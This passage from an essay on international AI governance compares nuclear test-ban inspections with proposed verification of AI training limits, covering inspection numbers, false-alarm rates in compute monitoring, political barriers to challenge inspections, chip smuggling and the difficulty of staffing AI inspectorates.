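Governments have to decide how to respond to suspicious evidence, and they have disagreed about how much evidence is enough. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

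An invented example shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose seismographs record 20 ambiguous events in a year, three of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. With three visits, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one test. With seven, they have a 75% chance. If deterrence requires a 50% chance, as in the first section's game, seven visits are enough but three are not. If there is only one secret test, inspectors have a 35% chance of finding it even with seven visits. Intelligence about where to look would raise all these chances.

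AI inspectors could face many more ambiguous events. Suppose one of 1,000 declared sites is running forbidden training, and monitoring software is 95% accurate at both detecting such training and clearing compliant sites. The software would wrongly flag about 50 sites, so a flagged site would have only about a 2% chance of being the violator. That chance could justify a closer look, but not restarting an AI race. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country each year might not cover the false alarms. Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training, so it is still unknown how many inspections would be enough.

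Politics can also prevent an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so no state has to make the accusation. This would avoid the veto in the MIRI draft, but a high rate of false alarms could soon exhaust the inspected state's patience.

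Governments can be slow to act on chip smuggling even within their own legal systems. In the largest case so far, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to the company involved and the public indictment. A treaty dispute between nuclear powers, with no court to settle it, could easily take longer. Daley therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be.

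### Where the comparison with arms control fails

Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, and producing them in a form suitable for weapons is the hardest step in making a bomb. Inspectors can therefore limit most of the danger by controlling the material. AI chips emit only heat, and the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which is much less certain than measuring plutonium.

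Those inspectors would also be hard to hire. Staff at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have changed little since 1997, but AI inspectors would have to revise theirs every 6 to 24 months to keep up with the technology.

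Daley sees a more fundamental difference between nuclear and AI agreements in what the parties want. Some nuclear agreements lasted partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it, and a few extra missiles would not change that. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading state would have much less reason to accept parity or to give its rival early warning of an advance. Daley thinks monitoring is more plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last. In that case, even an agreement that set no limits and only required states to declare large training runs could reduce the danger of surprise.
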